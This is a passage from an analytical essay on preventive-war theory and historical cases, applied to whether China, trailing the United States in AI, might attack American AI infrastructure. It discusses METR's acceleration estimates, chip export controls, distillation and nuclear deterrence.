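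The faster a state declined, the more it retrenched and avoided disputes, which preventive-war theory does not predict. Levy expects a fast shift to make war more likely, because the declining state has less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement with its rival.

The two claims may concern different kinds of decline. Losing a place in the economic ranking seldom changes a state's chance of winning a war much within a year or two, and Powell's bargaining model predicts war only when that chance falls far relative to what war would destroy. Monteiro and Debs call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". If so, most declining powers would have no reason to attack, and the states in the table would have faced an unusual kind of decline.

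In *Decline or Renewal?*, a review of MacDonald and Parent's later book, which lists sixteen cases, Zelikow (2019) criticises the economic measure of decline. The measure leaves out Germany's fears in 1914, because the German economy was not losing rank. It also dates Russia's decline to 1903, just before Japan attacked out of fear of Russia's growing strength in the Far East. Zelikow would prefer a list of times when countries seriously debated their own decline. He expects such a list might be three times as long and would still support MacDonald and Parent's main argument.

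China is his most interesting omission. Its relative power fell during the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, a failed drive to industrialise that caused a famine, and its government became more aggressive, breaking with the Soviet Union and attacking India. About a decade later, after the Cultural Revolution of the late 1960s had weakened China again, the same government under the same leader instead sought a rapprochement with the United States.

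Rising states also adjust their behavior. In Notre Dame's *Joseph Parent on what happens when great powers decline*, Parent says that rising powers are very cautious about declining ones. If they make concessions or slow their rise when an attack seems most likely, some of the most dangerous power shifts will end peacefully, and the statistics will understate how dangerous such shifts are.

### Copeland's strong but declining attackers

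In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is the strongest military power, once it expects to decline. By major wars he means those that draw in all the great powers and threaten the survival of some of them. He counts seven before 1900 and finds that the declining great power brought on each. He also argues that Germany's leaders waited to start both world wars until they saw that Germany was declining. People usually assume instead that a dissatisfied state is most dangerous while it is rising, according to an essay in The American Interest (2018).

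Copeland's theory distinguishes military power, economic power and potential power, meaning resources such as population that a state could turn into strength later. A state that leads in military power but is falling behind in either of the others expects to lose its military lead and be unable to regain it. He thinks war becomes more likely the deeper and more inevitable the decline appears.

How strong the attacker has to be depends on the number of great powers. When there are several, Copeland expects a major war only if the declining state has a large military lead, because the others can combine against it. Levy adds that a state which exhausts itself fighting one rival becomes vulnerable to the rest. When there are only two great powers, both dangers are smaller, and the declining state is less likely to find an ally strong enough to protect it. It may then attack when it is only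 equal to its rival, and sometimes when it is the weaker of the two. Copeland's examples are Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs, pairs that were about equal when they fought.

Copeland counts Germany as the strongest state in Europe, while the table shows its alliance well behind in soldiers and output. He cites an estimate by Kugler and William Domke that Germany was almost as powerful in 1914 as Britain, Russia and France combined. That estimate measures the military power a state actually brings to bear, whereas the table's figures measure what each side had available. Both describe 1914 accurately, but Germany's early success in the war suggests that Copeland's measure is a better guide to its initial chances. Germany is therefore weak evidence about how clearly inferior states behave.

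Japan's war of 1904 and Pakistan's of 1965 fall outside the theory because neither drew in all the great powers. Japan's attack in 1941 does not fit the theory's rule for systems with several great powers, since Japan was far from the strongest of them. Copeland argues that Japan attacked because it feared decline after other countries' trade restrictions threatened its supplies, and he regards the attack as a desperate choice between two evils.

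In the 1980s the Soviet Union was a declining second-ranked state in a two-power system, the situation in which Copeland's exception would allow an attack. It did not attack, probably because of nuclear weapons. Copeland does find that in the early Cold War the superpower that foresaw its own decline started each major crisis, so the pressure he describes may have caused confrontations even when it did not cause war.

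### Power shifts in the laboratory

Experimenters can choose who faces a power shift, so they don't have to rely on historical cases. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) turned Fearon's model into a game for 72 students. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a sum, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. Rejection stood for war. It cost each player a fifth of one round's sum and led to a lottery whose winner got everything from then on. The proposer's chance of winning was 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent afterwards, so the responder was in decline.

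After each round, a computer decided whether the game would continue, with a 70 percent chance of another round in one version and a 30 percent chance in the other. Fearon's model predicts that responders will fight at once in the longer game, because they have more to lose later, and accept a good enough offer in the shorter one. Once the players had some experience, responders rejected 63 percent of first-round offers in the longer game and 51 percent in the shorter one. The difference was larger for offers of at least half the sum, with rejection rates of 61 and 45 percent.

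The difference was modest but in the predicted direction. Many players fought in the shorter game, where the theory predicted peace, partly because proposers offered too little. An offer of 73 percent should have been enough to prevent a fight, but the average offer was 63 percent.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a simpler game with 470 students in Nanjing. The game had two stages, each with 10 tokens to divide. In each stage, a rising player offered a declining player a share, and the declining player could accept or fight. A fight at either stage decided who received all 20 tokens. In the basic version, the declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30 percent chance in the second, and a fight cost each player 5 tokens. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, more than the 10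 that the rising player could offer in that stage.

| Version | Change from the basic game | Prediction | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | – | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | Chance of winning falls from 70% to 30% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding promises | Rising player must keep its second-stage offer | Peace | 44.3% |
| Messages | Players can write to each other for two minutes first | War | 28.9% |
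| Same partner | Players stay in the same pairs and roles for 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Cheap war | Each player loses 1 token by fighting | War | 71.8% |
| Expensive war | Each player loses 9 tokens by fighting | Peace | 26.8% |

As the theory of the commitment problem predicts, rising players offered an average of less than half a token out of 10 when the basic game reached its second stage. Declining players ignored promises that were not binding. Binding promises reduced fighting by 12 percentage points but did not end it, because rising players often promised too little. When the two offers added up to at least 11 tokens, 32 percent of declining players still fought, compared with 60 percent when the total was lower.

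The cost of war had the largest effect. Raising it from 1 token to 9 cut the rate of fighting by 45 points. When war was expensive and the rising player offered all 10 tokens at the start, only 8 percent of declining players fought. Abbink and colleagues stress that war was never certain where the theory predicted it or completely absent where it predicted peace.

Repeated contact seems to have opposite effects in the two experiments. Tingley's longer game made the responder's future worse by adding rounds in which the responder would be the weaker side. In the Nanjing version where partners stayed the same, the players restarted the whole game each time, so the declining player was strong again and the players could build reputations. Continued dealings may therefore encourage peace when each side will have another chance to punish bad behaviour, and discourage it when one side is permanently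 losing that ability.

Both experiments started the declining player as the stronger side, so neither tested a weaker attacker. In the Nanjing game, a weaker player who only wanted tokens would have had no reason to attack. The game has only two stages, so the rising player can immediately hand over half of everything at stake, or 10 tokens. The declining player can expect more from fighting at once only if 20*p* − *c* is greater than 10, where *p* is its chance of winning and *c* is the cost of a fight. Even if *c* is zero, *p* must be above one half.

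In Tingley's longer game, a weaker player could have reason to attack if its chance of winning fell far enough. With a 70 percent chance of another round and the same cost of war, a player should fight under Fearon's condition if its chance of winning falls from 40 to 10 percent, but not if it falls from 40 to 20 percent.

Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, have registered an experiment in which the declining player has an option besides war: sanctions that slow the power shift. Trade makes both players richer but speeds up the shift. They expect war to be most common at a medium level of trade, where the shift is large and sanctions are weak. At a high level they expect peace, because the threat of severe sanctions restrains the rising player.

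### Which conditions hold up

The common feature with the strongest support is a plan for a limited war or one with low losses. Paul found such a plan in all six of his cases of weaker attackers, including the three that did not face a clearly widening gap, and players in the Nanjing experiment responded more to the cost of war than to any other factor. The Soviet Union, however, had no such plan. The players also knew what a war would cost, while real governments have to guess. Pakistan's leaders expected to fight only in Kashmir, and Japan's expected the Americans to settle. The important factor is therefore leaders' belief that a war will stay small, and that belief has often been wrong.

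The claim that an expected power shift raises the risk of war also holds up, though such a shift does not make war likely. Bell and Johnson's forecasts and both experiments support the claim, but Lemke's test does not. Most declining great powers reduce their commitments, and three of the attackers Paul studied did not need a widening gap to go to war. For a state that is already weaker, the shift probably has to be large, quick and possible to date, because a slow decline leaves time to find allies or make cuts.

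Distrust is too common to identify which rivalries will end in war. It still matters, because players in laboratory experiments exploited their new strength as they rose, and binding promises reduced fighting, though only if they were also generous.

The evidence on allies is mixed. Paul includes great-power support among his four causes, and British backing clearly helped Japan in 1904. But MacDonald and Parent found that powers in steep decline sign more alliance agreements and also avoid disputes. None of the statistical studies distinguishes allies that make an attack possible from allies that make it unnecessary.

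Whether a state can safely wait seems to matter most for large wars. The Soviet Union could do so because of its arsenal, whereas Japan's leaders in 1941 thought peace would ruin their country. Egypt and Argentina could also have waited without risking their survival, but they attacked because they wanted territory and expected a small war. A tolerable peace is therefore more likely to prevent a desperate attack than a limited one.

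## Would a state behind in AI expect to fall further behind?

A weaker state has most reason to attack when it expects its chances of winning to fall far and fast, and can predict when. China trails the United States in AI. Its developers have mostly stayed within a year of the American ones since 2023, and they gained ground on several public measures in 2026. But American companies now use AI to speed up their own research, which could turn a lead of months into a lasting one.

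### How a short lead could grow

Building better AI takes chips and data centres to train and run it, and people to write code and design experiments. AI systems now do part of that human work. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, each advance could speed up the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how such an "intelligence explosion" might quickly produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would be more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

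The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

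The estimate uses an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than other companies do. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

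Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts also keep a rival government from learning how fast it is falling behind.

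### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap ranging from four to fourteen months. For 2026, Epoch AI has compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, and found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January. Most of them are Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

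Other measures express the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7 percent in March (Business Today, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of about 3 percent. These figures may come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend, but the gap did shrink in Bloomberg's own estimates.

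A gap of a few percentage points on a test can hide a large difference in ability. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, seemed to have caught up on published tests, but the blogger scaling01 doubts that it had in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long.

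All these comparisons cover only released models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, and METR saw performance data for some of Anthropic's. If those companies kept their best models private for longer, the gap between released models could shrink even as the overall gap grew.

China is much further behind in compute than in models. In 2025, about three quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI clusters was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China, although the catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's total. The compute gap matters more as AI takes over research, because a country with a fifth of its rival's compute could run only about a fifth as many AI researchers, even if its models were equally good.

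### Is there a date to fear?

Russia's Great Programme and the American naval law of 1940 had stated sizes, and German and Japanese staffs could estimate when each would shift the balance of power. Nothing comparable exists for AI. The experts in the 2023 survey gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since become much shorter, and Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived.

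Data centre construction is the closest thing in AI to a shipbuilding schedule. Data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so a planner in Beijing could estimate how much compute the United States will have in two years. But that estimate would not show how good American AI will be. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so a planner who only counted chips would have missed it.

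A forecast based on METR's estimates shows how wide the uncertainty is. The table assumes that Chinese developers start seven months behind and shows how far behind they would be a year later, in months of progress at the pace before October 2025. Speeds are multiples of that pace. The table also assumes that the whole American frontier moves at the speed given, although METR studied only one company.

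| American pace | Chinese pace | Gap after a year (months of progress at the old pace) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 |
| 2.9 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |

The first three rows use METR's central estimate and the range it got from analysing the index in different ways. In 1941 the Japanese navy could forecast its share of American tonnage for each of the next three years. A Chinese planner with METR's figures could not tell whether the gap a year from now would be 8 months or 30 months, and would also have to guess how much Chinese research was speeding up.

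A lag can also stay the same length in months while the gap in ability grows. If Chinese developers doubled their pace seven months after the Americans did, they would still reach each American milestone seven months late. But the Americans would make as much progress in those seven months as they used to make in fourteen.

Even people with inside access disagree about whether AI models have crossed important thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

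Without a deadline, a trailing state has less reason to attack now rather than next year. The Soviet Union faced no deadline either when it lagged in computing. But leaders can believe in a deadline without good evidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about the balance of power. A deadline could also appear suddenly. If Beijing learned that an American laboratory's systems were rapidly improving themselves, it might think it had only weeks to act.

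### What leaders in Beijing and Washington seem to believe

A trailing state will fear the gap only if its leaders think AI will determine who is stronger. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, examines China's view in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley and may never do so.

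Other writers on China disagree about how much AGI matters there. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) traces an interest in general intelligence to the 2017 national AI plan and argues that Beijing sees AGI as a source of international power. A China-US Focus article notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential Chinese view treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. JPMorganChase analysts likewise say Washington is betting on the most advanced models and Beijing on using AI widely.

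A government that sees AI as something like electricity has less to fear from being a few months behind, because the benefits come from using the technology over many years. One that expects the first AGI to settle the rivalry would see the same lag as a disaster. Most of the public evidence suggests that Chinese leaders are closer to the first view. But a government that feared falling behind might not say so, and a paper from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, states that "no major power wants to fall behind".

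American leaders talk more as if one country will win. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. But the United States has also repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling chips to China, which is odd if its government expects this.

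The country that talks most about a decisive lead is therefore the one that is ahead. The danger of preventive war would probably be greater if their positions were reversed, and Stokes thinks China could reach AGI first through a surprise breakthrough. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his suggestion that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps* (Developpez.com, 2026), he also discusses bombing data centres, which he calls the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

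Stokes recommends a rehearsal in which American officials would work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI, though some headlines reported this as a proposal to bomb China. He also advises Washington to open diplomatic channels on AI and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. Officials might learn from the rehearsal that intervention would fail or that no one would know when to order it. Stokes thinks AGI might arrive gradually and unnoticed, with no clear line between having it and not having it.

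He therefore wants the government to track the resources that go into AGI and the performance of leading systems. This could correct false alarms, since governments often wrongly believe their chances are running out. But it could also give a frightened government a forecast of when its chances will run out, which it now lacks.

Rendall and colleagues give another reason why fear of AI may not lead to war. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and leaders with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They would then be careless about losing control of AI, but also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reacted similarly to the CNAS report in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026). It called the idea extremely reckless and objected to using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure.

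This protection will probably weaken as the evidence accumulates. METR's estimate concerns something that is already happening. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. A large and growing lead in cyberattacks or weapons design would also be enough to alarm leaders who don't believe in superintelligence.

### Chip controls and the oil embargo

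The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Like the oil embargo of 1941, the controls deny a rival something it cannot make in the quantity or quality it needs. China can make AI chips, but its best ones are behind those of Nvidia, the American market leader. Epoch's research finds that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply (summarised in Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

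The 1941 oil embargo on Japan was sudden and nearly complete, but the chip controls have worked more like the adjustable licensing that Roosevelt originally intended. Washington has both tightened and loosened them several times, and it now allows Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip in return for a quarter of the proceeds. In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, Janet Egan and James Sanders argue that these sales threaten a key American advantage. The sales also make it harder for anyone in Beijing to argue that supplies are about to end.

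The biggest difference is that Japan's oil stocks ran down every month, while chips are not used up. Apart from breakdowns, a chip will do the same work in three years as it does today, although it will be slow and expensive to run compared with newer ones.

Suppose a trailing state has 20 units of compute, its rival has 100, and an embargo cuts off the trailing state's new supplies while the rival's compute doubles every year. After three years the rival has 800 units, and the trailing state has gone from a fifth of its rival's compute to a fortieth. But unlike a navy without oil, which cannot leave port, the trailing state can still train and run every model it could before.

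The same chips also become more useful over time, because developers find ways to get more out of them. Japan could ration its oil, but it could not make a battleship go ten times as far on each ton. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology has. Chinese companies have done much of the work of improving efficiency. In testimony to Congress, Chan describes models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and a DeepSeek method that cuts the computing and memory needed to process long texts.

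Controls on chipmaking equipment take effect more slowly than controls on chips, but may matter more. Egan and Michelle Nie argue that limiting China's access to chips restricts what it can acquire today, while limiting its access to chipmaking equipment restricts what it can produce for years. The effect of equipment controls is closer to the Soviet Union's long technological lag than to Japan's oil shortage.

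Washington also has not tied its chip controls to anything like Hull's demand that Japan leave China, so Beijing does not face a choice between war and giving up territory.

However, oil and chips are similar in one worrying way. Japan could seize oilfields in the Dutch East Indies, and a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. China's leaders would also fear the controls more if they thought that whoever had the most compute in the next year or two would reach AGI first. A fortieth of the rival's compute might be enough to run a modern economy's AI, but it would not be enough to win that race.

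### Ways to catch up

Much of AI is knowledge, which spreads, whereas Germany could not copy Russia's recruits in 1914 and Japan could not copy American shipyards. The simplest way for a trailing developer to catch up is distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum, whose study appears in the CNAS digest, describe how Chinese developers have used distillation without permission to get around their shortage of compute.

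Distillation is more useful for staying close to the leader than for overtaking it, because the leader's model has to exist first and the follower needs access to it. American companies can limit that access by blocking suspicious accounts or releasing their best models later. Outsiders cannot distil a model that a company uses only for its own research.

Open models also spread progress. Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their best systems and often describe how they built them, so competitors can build on the work. Chan notes that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has adopted DeepSeek's method for processing long texts. Publishing also helps American companies by showing them what works, but it probably helps the country with less compute more.

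Some chips reach China despite the export controls. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers sent about $3 billion worth through Malaysia. That could matter a great deal to a single laboratory, but it is small beside the hundreds of billions that American companies are spending on data centres, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Smuggling alone could not close the gap in compute.

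Domestic chips could eventually help China narrow the gap. Commentators at Brookings think US export controls give Chinese policymakers a reason to build a self-reliant chip industry. Huawei and other Chinese companies already design AI chips, but China's factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A state that expects to solve this problem in five or ten years has a reason to wait, unless it thinks AGI will settle the rivalry sooner.

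Espionage is another option, and some analysts think it could make any lead short-lived. Soviet industry could make little use of the Western technology that the KGB stole, but China would find stolen designs easier to use because its electronics industry is far stronger and its developers already build models close to the frontier.

Beijing therefore has good reason to expect to stay a few months behind, and no clear reason to think it will fall much further back. But distillation, open research and legal chip purchases all depend partly on American companies and officials. If American laboratories used AI to do most of their research and stopped releasing their best models, China would lose its easiest way to keep up and its best way to measure the gap.

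## Would an attack look worthwhile to a state behind in AI?

A government that expects to fall behind can justify a war only if it also thinks that force would work, that it could bear the consequences, and that its rival would otherwise exploit the advantage. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this reasoning to AGI and judged preventive war unlikely. They thought a state with AGI was somewhat more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a state without AGI was to attack to prevent one.

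### What the attacker would have to believe

The study's four variables are the size and character of the expected power shift, how well preventive action would work, what the state would lose by taking it, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. The last includes fear of invasion and fear that the rival would make excessive demands once it was stronger. Clark quotes the variables from a later version of the study in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter.

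Three of the variables correspond to parts of Powell's and Fearon's models: the fall in a state's chances, the destruction a war would cause, and the commitment problem. The effectiveness of an attack is added because winning a war settles the dispute permanently in those models, while a strike on an AI programme might only delay the programme.

According to the study, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the conclusion that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Burdette and three colleagues reached a similar view in an article on six ways AI could cause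 a war, and RAND summarised the article with the advice not to lose sleep.

### Why the leader might be the likelier attacker

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and found more reason to worry about a state that has AGI and is about to lose its monopoly than about a state that is behind. The comparison with 1941 suggests the opposite. The United States restricts China's access to chips as it once restricted Japan's access to oil, and by this reasoning the pressure could lead China to attack.

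Their four variables suggest why. Before AGI exists, a trailing state would have to go to war over a forecast. Once one state has AGI, its leaders know what the technology can do and can see that a rival is close to getting it. They might also have better weapons and cyber tools, which would lead them to expect fewer losses and a better chance of success. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, says a country with AGI might have an incentive to launch a war of conquest before its rivals got AGI too.

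Powell's condition for very patient states leads to the same result, because a strong state has further to fall. Suppose a state with a monopoly on AGI would win a war with probability 0.9 now and 0.5 after its rival catches up. Fighting now could make sense for it if war destroyed less than about 29 percent of what was at stake. For a trailing state whose chances were about to fall from 0.2 to zero, the limit would be about 17 percent. This also matches Copeland's pattern, in which the strongest state starts a major war when it expects to decline.

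A monopoly on AGI might not produce this result. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb but did not attack to prevent it. They had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe, and a surprise attack would have been hard to justify at home. A state with a new, untested AGI might be in a similar position.

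A monopoly might also be too short to use. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. They add that a state temporarily ahead would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last. If China stayed seven months behind, the United States would have seven months to turn AGI into usable weapons before its monopoly ended.

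The trailing state may also have more at stake. A leader that loses its monopoly is still a great power with AGI, whereas a trailing state may fear for its independence, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. The finding therefore depends heavily on the claim that an attack would be easier and more effective for the leader. If that claim is right, the trailing state also has reason to fear a preventive attack by the leader, and it might strike first to preempt one.

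### Could force close the gap?

In another paper from that collection, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller lists possible targets of a preventive attack: computing hardware and its power supply, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. Japan attacked in 1941 to capture oil it could use, but an attack on another country's data centres would capture nothing, so it could only slow the rival down.

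The table shows how much time China might gain from an attack. It uses the earlier forecast's assumptions that China starts seven months behind and the United States moves twice as fast. It also assumes that the attack stops all American progress for a while, that progress then resumes at its old pace, and that China suffers no retaliation.

| American progress stops for | Gap after one year (months of progress at the old pace) | Gap after two years |
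|---|---|---|
| No time | 19 | 31 |
| 3 months | 13 | 25 |
| 6 months | 7 | 19 |
| 12 months | China 5 ahead | 7 |

Under these generous assumptions, a six-month halt offsets one year of widening in the gap. Even after a full year's halt, China would be as far behind after two years as when it started. To keep the gap from widening further, it would have to attack repeatedly, and the target would now be expecting it.

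Stopping all American progress would also be very hard. Several American companies build frontier models, using many sites. A trained model's parameters are a file that a company can copy to many places, so losing a data centre does not mean losing the model. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

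*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay by Delaney from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives reasons why an attack might look worthwhile. Computing power is still concentrated, and the largest sites are relatively easy to damage. Protecting them or moving the work elsewhere would take time and money, which might let China catch up. An attacker might also undermine trust in the models, since American commanders might not dare to use one they thought a rival had tampered with.

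Iran is much weaker than the United States, but in March 2026 it damaged an American company's computing infrastructure by bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. However, the two countries were already fighting, and the buildings were across the Gulf from Iran, not in the United States. The strikes show that data centres have become military targets and that ordinary commercial buildings are vulnerable, but not that a state could hold back a rival's AI research by bombing.

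In the later version of their study, Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spare capacity, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

An attack would also probably cut China off from the American models and chips that help it keep up. Mueller suggests that Beijing might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what it could, and try to use the technology better than they do. In that case, bombing the laboratories would destroy the work China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, which would make an American lead less frightening.

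### Could the war be kept limited?

The attackers in the historical cases usually planned a small or short war. A state behind in AI could plan something smaller still, such as a cyberattack that damages a rival's work without killing anyone. Governments already carry out cyberattacks on each other without going to war. Delaney ranks the possible measures from least to most severe as cyberattacks, covert sabotage, missile strikes and nuclear weapons, and thinks each is much less likely than the one before.

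China probably could not carry out an attack on the American AI industry that was both limited and effective. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide or deny may have small effects. Crippling the industry by physical force would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties, and the American government would know who was responsible.

A limited-aims strategy also normally gives the attacker territory to hold while it bargains. Egypt had troops on the east bank of the Suez Canal in 1973, and Argentina had the Falklands. Sabotage leaves the attacker with nothing to trade except a promise to stop. Delaney thinks that could still be enough for a deal, because a China frightened enough to attack American AI projects would probably accept limits on its own projects, and both countries could then slow down.

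Pakistan's leaders in 1965 thought an attack in disputed territory would not bring an invasion across the recognised border. An attack on data centres in Virginia or Texas would cross a recognised border from the start. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the rest of the economy and to military power, so the other side may see an attack on it as more serious than the attacker intended.

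An attacker can get around this problem only by hiding its identity. Mueller thinks threats of retaliation may do little to deter a government that expects to stay hidden. Attacks that need few resources are also hard to deter with good defences, because they may be worth trying even if they will probably fail. Mueller therefore considers small, deniable attacks harder to prevent than a major war, where the losses are obvious, and warns that a small attack can grow into a large one. Of the routes to war in this section, this is the easiest to imagine, because no leader has to decide to start a war.

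### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons made decline tolerable for the Soviet Union. Fearon argues in the same collection that they would also make falling behind in AI tolerable. To escape mutual vulnerability, the state with AGI would need either an attack that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. He thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either.

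An attacker would have to find and destroy a large arsenal's submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stocks at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work in an operation that nobody could test in advance. Better intelligence does not remove this problem, because the defender can add decoys, move its forces at random, and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. If missile defences made a state lose confidence in its missiles, it could find other ways to deliver its weapons.

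Fearon illustrates the result with North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now even a coalition of its rivals could not safely invade. Nuclear weapons make relative size matter less, so faster growth from AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

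He compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, in which size and skill decide the winner, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. The side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war wins the auction, and that is usually the side that cares more about the outcome. A state behind in AI could still accept a high risk of nuclear war to survive.

If Fearon is right, a trailing state's chance of surviving as an independent country hardly falls when its rival reaches AGI. The left side of Powell's inequality is then close to zero, while the right side, the amount saved by peace, is very large. Attacking the leader would therefore not make sense. A war by the leader to protect its monopoly would make little more sense, because the target could still destroy some of the leader's cities.

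Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at conventional war. Armies adapt under pressure, so even a perfect artificial intelligence would struggle to win quickly. If policymakers accept this, preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely.

But policymakers may not accept it. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Gorbachev took a milder version of this fear seriously when Reagan proposed missile defences, but he responded with diplomacy. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so its leaders might worry sooner.

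Fearon accepts that if AGI made a first strike even slightly more promising, the other side would build more weapons or put them on higher alert, and in a crisis each government might fear that the other was about to attack. He still thinks a planned nuclear attack would be unlikely, since few leaders would stake their country on an operation they could not test.

### Taiwan

Fearon's argument applies to the survival of nuclear states, but much less strongly to territory that both sides care about but neither needs to survive. He includes Taiwan among the disputes nuclear powers might fight over.

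A war over Taiwan, unlike a strike on American data centres, would offer China something it wants for other reasons. Such a war would also resemble the wars planned in the historical cases, because China could hope to seize the island quickly and then bargain.
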